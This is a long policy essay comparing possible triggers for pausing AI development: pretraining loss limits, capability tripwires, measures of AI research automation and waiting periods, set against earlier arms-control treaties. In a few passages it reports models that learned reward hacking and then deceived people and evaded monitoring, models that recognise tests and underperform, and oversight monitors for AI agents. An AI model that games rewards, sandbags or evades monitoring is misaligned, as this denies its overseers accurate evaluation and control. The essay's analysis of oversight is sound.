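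Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on overall capability. So at the current frontier, large falls in loss still come with large gains in capability.

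### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve on 4 December in his answer to Pachocki. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he found three faults with using it as the basis for a limit.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. The Japanese news site oaoage gives the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

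| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored twelve points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also had nearly equal losses, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining.

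These examples come from a period when reinforcement learning was improving quickly and pretraining was not, which makes loss look worse than it would in 2026. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of the gap from 19 models whose developers had published the weights. They appeared between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best published models improved by 13.3 points a year:

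6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

The 95% range is 35% to 75%. If these results hold for the leading companies, a limit on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they hold, especially if developers under a limit put all their effort into post-training. But post-training may depend on better pretrained models, in which case a limit would slow it too.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can raise the reported loss without weakening the model, by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that he thinks this would cost almost nothing.

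His last objection is that companies barred from better pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025 in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations their training had not covered.

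That danger is real, but companies already have a strong incentive to use as much reinforcement learning as they can, because it works. A loss limit would add to that incentive. MIRI's draft treaty limits post-training as well, and the objection supports doing that at least as much as it supports leaving pretraining alone.

Kaplan wants developers to track three measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies could use these measures with the waiting period Amodei proposed for new models. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two scientists partly agree, though they work for rival companies.

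Kaplan's additions describe the danger more directly than loss does, but unlike loss, they have no formula. They may also be harder to check publicly. When METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined research speed-up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The same text in more tokens

Even the formula produces different results for equally good models, because each developer decides how to split text into tokens. Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day Pachocki's post appeared. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token covers less text and is easier to predict, which lowers the average loss.

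Take a passage of 1,000 characters and two models that predict it equally well. Adding up the negative logarithms for the whole passage gives 200 for both. Their tokenizers, the programs that cut up the text, divide it differently:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 200 / 250 = 0.80 | 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 |
| Model B | 320 | 200 / 320 = 0.625 | 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 |

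A limit of 0.70 per token would stop model B and let model A continue. A company could also move its models away from the limit by switching to a tokenizer with fewer, longer tokens. Measuring loss per character removes both problems, because the passage has 1,000 characters under any tokenizer. For model A, a limit of 0.70 per token equals 0.70 × 250 / 1,000 = 0.175 per character. For model B, the same per-character limit equals about 0.55 per token.

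OpenAI's employees replied that such an adjustment is easy. The arithmetic is easy, and Ivanov made a similar correction for all 19 of his models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures can't be compared directly, because each company measured its models on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Nobody outside the companies can tell from the curves which company is nearer to a common limit.

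Loss levels can be compared only if everyone measures them on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily. The text would have to be newer than the training data of every model tested, since a model that has memorised a passage predicts it too well and causes a false alarm. It would also have to stay hidden. Under a loss limit, unlike in an ordinary benchmark, the developer wants a worse score, and if it saw the text in advance it could train the model to do badly on those passages.

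The choice of text still matters. Patel and Han did not compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset, because the models had trained on different data and each would have an advantage on text similar to what it had trained on. Ord similarly criticized OpenAI's curve because recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Ivanov, however, found nearly the same main result with three mixtures (web text, code and miscellaneous material), though individual datasets agreed less well. A treaty should therefore use a broad mixture and fix the weight of each part in advance.

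The parties would also have to fix how much preceding text a model gets for each prediction, since more context makes prediction easier. When the hidden dataset gets old and the testers replace it, the new text may be harder or easier to predict, so they need to run some older models on both versions and adjust the limit to match. The American and Soviet governments began to apply their limit on nuclear tests before agreeing on a similar calibration, and they argued over it for more than a decade.

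Random error is easier to control here than it was for the seismologists. Suppose the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average over a test of 10,000 tokens then has a standard error of 1.5 / √10,000 = 0.015 and a 95% margin of about ±0.03, which is equivalent to ten weeks of a developer's progress at the recent rate. A test of a million tokens reduces the margin to ±0.003, or about a week of progress. In practice the testers would need more text than this because tokens from the same document resemble one another, but more text is easy to get.

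Access is a bigger problem because the testers need the model as it stands after pretraining, together with the probabilities it assigns, and most leading companies publish neither. The company would see the hidden text if it ran the test itself, and would lose control of its most valuable secret if the inspectors took the model away. They could instead run the test together on an isolated machine at the company's site. That works only for models the inspectors know about, so the parties would still need to watch chips and electricity to detect secret training runs.

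### Raising the loss on purpose

Larsen and colleagues give a simple example of gaming. A model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero will never write it, but can still be extremely capable. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

An auditor would notice that at once, but a subtler version could work. Suppose a developer trains a model whose true loss is 0.68 to assign a probability of one in a million to a scattered 1% of tokens. Each of them now has a loss of 13.8:

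measured loss = 0.99 × 0.68 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.81

The model's reported loss is now well above a limit of 0.70, and the developer could repair the damage during post-training. To catch this, Larsen and colleagues would let auditors read the training code and inspect the data. The auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. If the loss drops sharply after training on a small amount of ordinary text, the reported figure was too high.

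An auditor would sometimes have to judge, without a clear answer, whether a company had gamed the test or merely changed its methods. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text, but the models might then do worse at predicting the next token. The company might also add data that worsens the loss in a way that a short round of training cannot undo.

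Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that loss is still harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, unless someone deliberately sabotages the result on a known dataset. That risk is another reason to keep the dataset hidden. Larsen and colleagues also consider a rule based on loss harder to game than one requiring a company to write a convincing safety case, because it at least starts from a number.

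### Progress that builds up behind the limit

A company barred from training a better model can still look for better training methods. Researchers call the accumulated, unused discoveries an "overhang". If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a company that stops at the limit for two years could afterwards get 36 times as much from each operation. When the limit ends, or when the company breaks it, capabilities could jump to almost where they would have been without it. A spy or a departing employee could also pass the methods to a rival, who would then need far less compute to overtake everyone else.

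The obvious remedy is to restrict pretraining research as well, and Larsen and colleagues would favour the proposal much more strongly if it included this. But the restriction would again require a definition of capabilities work, which is difficult to write. They also point out that almost every scheme for slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. Companies subject to a cap on research compute keep the chips and can turn them back to research, and a required delay before deployment leaves companies with finished models they have not yet used. Pachocki's version leaves a somewhat smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities would, because companies can still make progress in post-training.

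Whether the overhang outweighs the benefit depends on what people do with the extra time. Two years of work on monitoring might be worth a rapid catch-up afterwards, especially if the parties raise the permitted capability in steps. If the parties learn little, the limit will have replaced steady progress with a sudden jump. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he prefers caps on compute.

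Larsen and colleagues still support a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates. They think that AI needs to slow down now, that the third party would probably notice blatant gaming, and that the companies could amend the standard once they had one. They also concede that post-training existing pretrained models may already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, that researcher could most likely build still more capable systems without anyone crossing the loss limit, which would defeat the limit's main purpose.

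They worry little about the missing link between a loss and a particular danger, because they would slow down at today's level anyway. A hesitant government would worry more, and would ask why its best laboratory should have to stop at a loss of 0.70 but not at 0.72. Nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from one company's models, and he does not forecast what they will be able to do at that loss.

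## Capability tests and AI research automation as triggers

A trigger condition can also name the dangerous ability itself, which avoids having to link a pretraining loss to a particular harm. For example, a pause might take effect as soon as a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. But somebody has to establish that the model can do this, with enough certainty to bind a government that would prefer to continue development.

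### Tripwire capabilities

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, discussed commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with a delay to release or development if they are not. He called capability X a tripwire. His six candidates were the ability to:

- advise a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon;
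- help a moderately funded state programme build much more damaging weapons of that kind;
- make professional persuasion far cheaper for the effect it has;
- greatly strengthen such a state's cyber operations;
- greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable software vulnerabilities;
- automate or greatly speed up AI research.

He looked for threats with some real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also wanted threats that are difficult to protect against, since a developer can adopt easy protections without waiting for a tripwire.

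The thresholds companies had published by then were vague, and newer wording is vague too. Karnofsky quotes the first three examples in the table. The fourth is the name of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, cited in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The last comes from the law Amodei proposed in November.

| Threshold | Wording | What readers could dispute |
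|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" | How much help is significant |
| OpenAI, 2023 | "meaningfully improved assistance" | Whether saving a student some time is enough |
| Anthropic, 2023 | "substantially increase the risk" of catastrophic harm | How large an increase over search engines and textbooks |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "dramatic acceleration" | Whether a doubling is dramatic |
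| Amodei's proposed law, 2026 | "significantly greater capabilities" | Greater at what, and by how much |

Vague thresholds did little harm while models failed even easy tests, because the models fell short on any reading, but the wording matters once models pass those tests. Karnofsky proposed the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For example, testers might see whether a model can guide an amateur through the whole of a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon of concern. They can then design tests that are easier to run and that cover skills the full task requires. A model that fails those probably lacks the dangerous ability.

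Karnofsky thought that once a model passes the limit eval, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the ability, and act accordingly. The model might still be harmless outside the laboratory, but no better test would be left. A treaty could adopt Karnofsky's rule as its default, so that the parties decide who bears the burden of the remaining uncertainty before any of them has a model to protect.

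### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had crossed the threshold for "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest grade for dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra* (2026), a Korean account of the announcement, reports that Astra could find an unknown flaw in a well-maintained browser and develop it into a working attack without step-by-step human direction. Each of those two steps would take a skilled researcher weeks. OpenAI had given all its earlier models the lower grade of "High". The new grade required safeguards during development as well as before release.

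OpenAI released the model within days. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that the company had paused it a month earlier for triggering safety protocols. On 5 November, OpenAI released a version tuned for security work, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that only selected customers had access at first. In OpenAI's own tests, this version reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and turned 948 of them into working attacks, compared with 166 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest grade on OpenAI's scale therefore led to safeguards and restricted access to one version, but did not prevent the main model's release.

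An outside test followed three months after the announcement. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that the British government institute has built. It has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier network and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

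The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. No rule required anyone to stop training or withdraw a model.

If a treaty had required OpenAI to stop as soon as a model broke into this network, the company's lawyers would have had three reasonable objections. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives all three as reasons for caution.

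The answer to the first objection depends on which danger the parties fear. Testing without safeguards makes sense if they fear that someone will steal the model or that it will act on its own inside the company. If they fear misuse by customers, the testers should leave the safeguards on and try to get around them. A treaty would have to specify which of these tests to use. The setup error is easier to deal with because the testers can correct it and repeat the test. Another 12 runs would cost about $2,000, at the median of $168 a run.

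The number of runs also matters. Twelve successes in 12 attempts show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least 78%. Failures are much less informative. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts would fail all 12 runs 54% of the time:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

If a model succeeds in 5% of runs, testers would need 59 runs, at a cost of about $10,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who kept trying would need 20 attempts on average, at a cost of about $3,400. The parties would therefore do better to base the limit on what an attacker could achieve with a fixed budget than on the share of runs that succeed.

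### What a low score leaves open

A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. Testers may get a higher score from the same model by giving it better tools, more time or further training. GPT-6 Cyber is a tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, so any test of Astra in September would have missed whatever the extra tuning added. A treaty that relies on such tests should specify a minimum budget for elicitation and let testers tune the model themselves.

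Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, or perform below their true ability. A developer facing a pause would have little reason to correct this. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks it. Similarly, a short test flight could not prove that the 9M729 missile lacked a longer range.

The most widely cited measure of general ability has a different problem: the models are outgrowing it. METR times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. Its formula can be written as:

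chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^α)

A model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length, t, is the time an expert needs for the task, and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and α is 1, the model has a 33% chance of success on a 32-hour task and an 80% chance on a 4-hour one. A clause that set a limit of "16 hours" without a success rate could be wrong by a factor of four, because this model's horizon is 16 hours at 50% success but 4 hours at 80%.

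For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. On the original set of tasks, the length that frontier models could complete doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The uncertainty for this one model therefore covers:

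log₂(55 / 8.5) × 4 ≈ 11 months

A million-token test of pretraining loss has a random error of about a week. With an error of 11 months, a government whose model measured 16 hours could not prove that the model was below a 24-hour limit, and others could not prove that the model had passed it.

Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the range gets so wide because the test contains few very long tasks, the human times for those are often guesses, and the best models now complete nearly all the tasks. In January she had predicted that the leading time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 was already estimated at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she considered her forecast much too low.

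In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models designed tests for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to what research requires, but somebody has to judge the answers. An automatic test is easier for rival governments to repeat, while a test of judgement is better evidence of whether AI can replace researchers, so a treaty would probably need both.

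### Capability has no natural unit

Even a test that never ran out of hard tasks might not support every kind of trigger. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a true unit, one that always stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. Scores on a maths test, for example, rank people without measuring how far apart they are. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better.

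Time horizons may also have this problem, even though they are measured in hours. Lewis points out that if hours measured capability directly, the 426-minute increase from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a greater advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in time horizons could reflect steady growth in ability.

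Indexes that combine many tests have the same weakness. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. The gain in points doubled in the second year, but the pace of improvement stayed the same if each point above 110 represents half as much improvement as a point below it. We can't tell from the scores whether that is the case. The choice of tests also affects how fast progress appears to be. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Lewis thinks the apparent acceleration of 2024 may come partly from the many new tests introduced around then, which suited the new models' strengths in reasoning.

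Parties can still use a fixed threshold despite his argument, because checking whether a model scores above an agreed level on an agreed test requires only the order of the scores. But his argument is a serious objection to a speed limit, which requires each point on the scale to represent the same gain in capability.

The parties could still agree to use one index without believing that it measures real capability. They would have to fix the list of tests and the formula, and the best models would soon reach the maximum score. Adding harder tests would change the scale. Running older models on both versions, as for a new loss dataset, would help the testers link the two scales, but the link would rest on assumptions that a losing party could dispute.

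### How much of the research AI does

The last of Karnofsky's six tripwires comes closest to the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures for tracking recursive self-improvement: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company built the first measure:

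1. It compiled about 15,000 research tasks from internal work records, messages and documents from July.
2. It grouped them into 378 detailed types of task, within a larger hierarchy.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded the types on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the work entirely on its own.

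With a simple random sample of 15,000 tasks, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point. The result could depend far more on where the line falls between collaborating and leading, which Claude decided in this case. Anthropic also chose the records and the categories. None of this suggests that the company tried to mislead anyone, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by grading alone. But if the limit for a pause were 30%, a small change in the grader's instructions might determine whether it was reached.

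The oversight figures are even harder to interpret. A system that checks agents' actions in real time blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many forbidden actions. Testers could tell which by planting forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

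Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

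Google counted code changes and Anthropic counted research tasks, so the remaining 12% at Google and the 26% at Anthropic aren't comparable. An outsider can't tell from the published figures whether AI contributed less at Google or the companies only described similar work differently. A common limit would require one definition of a task and one grader, preferably one that neither company had trained.

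### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A measure of AI's share of the work does not show how much faster the work goes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to estimate this from inside Anthropic, with better access than any outsider had received. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

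METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8. The parties to a treaty would need to specify whether the trigger counts the total speed-up or only the part due to AI, because a company can also go faster by hiring people or buying chips.

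The figures from Anthropic and METR cluster around 2, which makes 2 an awkward place for a limit.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significant speed-up, but less than 2 |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR, from Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
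| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The first three rows come from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its best estimate was below 2 and it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the company was to 2.

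Take the fourth row and suppose that a pause begins when the speed-up exceeds 2. The range from 1.5 to 2.8 implies a one-sided margin of about a factor of 1.3. The result then depends on who has to prove what:

- A regulator who must show with 95% confidence that the speed-up exceeds 2 needs a measurement of at least 2 × 1.3 = 2.6.
- A developer who must show with the same confidence that it is below 2 needs a measurement of at most 2 / 1.3 ≈ 1.5.

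A measurement of 1.9 proves neither, so the same evidence lets research continue under the first rule and stops it under the second. The margin includes only statistical error, and when METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Informed readers did differ on whether Anthropic's models had crossed its thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the company had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, but notes that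 METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, and the same information could help a rival government. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. Russia's critics could not offer that much when their evidence on the 9M729 was secret.

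Access to the redacted evidence would not have been enough to produce agreement. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. METR (2026) had judged that the evidence in Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Several teams could examine the same confidential data separately and submit their answers before seeing one another's, but the treaty would still need a rule for cases where they disagreed about whether a company had crossed the limit.

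### A waiting period that starts with a date

Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a model that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports that power, but sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor. The law would also impose a waiting period, which requires less judgement from a regulator. A company that has trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

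If training ends on 1 March, a 60-day wait lasts until 30 April. Nobody has to measure a speed-up or prove a danger before the wait begins, and a company does not gain the right to use the model early by staying silent. This trigger is therefore one of the easier ones to apply, but it delays only one use of a model, and development continues.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

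Two studies used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much such waits would delay AI progress. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
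|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60–90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60–90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Häggström, who considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if each delayed the whole process by its full length. Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, which Lifland estimates will delay dangerous capabilities by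 two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate somewhat underestimates the effect.

These numbers all come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so the exact day counts mean little, and the comparison between policies is more useful. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly as practice but wants a much longer wait.

The date is also hard to pin down, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and often continue to train it after release. A company could use a nearly finished copy for research while delaying the official end of training, or release ten small improvements and argue that none was "significantly" better than the last. The first tactic would fail if the wait started when the company notified the regulator and research use was also banned before then, because a late notice would only prolong the ban. To prevent the second, the parties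 could compare each model with the last one that completed a full wait, so that small improvements add up. That comparison needs only an agreed test and a fixed margin, so it avoids most of Lewis's criticism.

### Precursor traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September, takes the opposite approach to Amodei's calendar. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, so that the ban applies before anyone has built superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development.

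Using precursor traits as the trigger is a sensible answer to the objection that a test for superintelligence would come too late, because it sets the threshold below superintelligence. But the lower the drafters set the threshold, the more existing systems it covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes that complaint in its title. If it is right, the condition would already be met on the day the law took effect, so the traits would not act as a trigger. Supporters of an immediate pause might welcome that, but a government that had signed a conditional treaty because it expected years of normal development would not.

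In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. It would restrict less of today's AI, but a regulator would have to decide when a company's use of AI in research had become self-improvement. Anthropic has used models for years to write code that filters data and to make its chips' calculations more efficient. Amodei describes a broad spectrum between these uses and a model that builds its successor alone, and the drafters would have to choose where on it the ban starts.

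## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares seven treaties with the four measures proposed for AI. The last column gives the time from the first evidence of a breach to a finding or, where there was none, to whatever came closest.

| | What someone observes | Who holds the data | Can an outsider check? | Size of the error | Who decides | Default outcome | First evidence to finding |
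|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Production and trade in chemicals | Governments | Partly, from the air | ±5 on a rise of 13 gigagrams a year (CFC-11) | Meeting of the Parties | No automatic penalty | 5 years to publication (CFC-11) |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material | Plant operators, inspectors | If the state admits inspectors | 263 kg of plutonium a year at a large plant, if measurements err by 1% | IAEA Board, by vote | None | Under 1 year (North Korea) to 6 years (Iran) |
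| Threshold Test Ban | Ground motion from a test | Each side's own stations | Yes, from abroad | A factor of 2, plus bias | Each government for itself | None | 14 years, to a US finding of no major breach |
| ABM Treaty | A radar's place, direction and purpose | Satellite operators; its owner for the purpose | Place and direction only | Almost none for place | Both governments, by consent | None | 6 years, to a Soviet admission |
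| INF Treaty | A missile's range | Russia; US intelligence, in secret | No | Never published | Both governments, by consent | None | No joint finding |
| Naval treaty of 1936 | Size of foreign warships | Japan, in secret | Only by estimate | Almost 30% too low | Each party for itself | Limits lapse after three months | Under 3 months |
| Iran deal of 2015 | Enriched uranium, centrifuges | Iran, inspectors | While inspectors have access | Not at issue | Any participant can start snapback | Sanctions return after 30 days | 6 years from breach to notice |
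| Training compute | Chips and their use | Developers, chip makers | Large sites well, small ones poorly | A factor of 4 for an informed outsider | Nobody yet | In MIRI's draft, unverified chips go off | No case yet |
| Pretraining loss | Errors in predicting hidden text | Developers | Only with the model | ±0.003 on a million tokens, if nobody games it | Nobody yet | None proposed | No case yet |
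| Capability tests | Success at set tasks | Developers, testers | Only with the model | 8.5 to 55 hours for one time horizon | Developers | None | 3 months from OpenAI's "Critical" rating to an outside test |
| AI research automation | AI's share of the work, speed-up | Developers | Only from inside | 1.5 to 2.8, around an estimate of 1.9 | Developers | None | 11 weeks, without an agreed finding |

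These seven treaties are a small sample, biased toward those that caused disputes because the others leave little to study. The patterns below are suggestions about what goes wrong, and each has at least one counterexample.

Governments argued more about purposes than about proxies. In the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar, they disputed what it was for, though everyone agreed on where it stood. The exception is the Threshold Test Ban, which limited explosive yield. Yield in kilotons doesn't depend on intention, but the United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on how to measure it. The same is largely true of pretraining loss today.

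Exact numbers did not keep politics out of the findings. The IAEA measures plutonium in kilograms, but 35 governments then vote on the finding. The gun-calibre clause of 1936 was an exception because it changed a limit on a fixed date without a vote or an argument, though it only relaxed a restriction. A pause clause need not accuse anyone either, since training a very capable model before the pause is lawful, but the leading laboratory would lose its lead.

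Independent data usually mattered more than precise wording. The ban on CFC-11 was clear, but secret factories kept running until scientists measured the air. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) go further in *Trust but Quantify*, arguing that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. Russia's CFC phase-out counts against this, because it relied on Russia's own figures throughout. Russia had some reason to report its breach, though, because it had asked for relief and wanted the donors' money.

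How quickly governments reached a finding depended more on the default outcome than on the size of the error. The naval powers acted within three months despite misjudging Japan's ships by thousands of tons. The United States could measure the Krasnoyarsk radar's position almost exactly but waited six years. Iran fits this pattern less well, because snapback had a powerful default but some government had to start it, and for six years none of the European governments wanted to.

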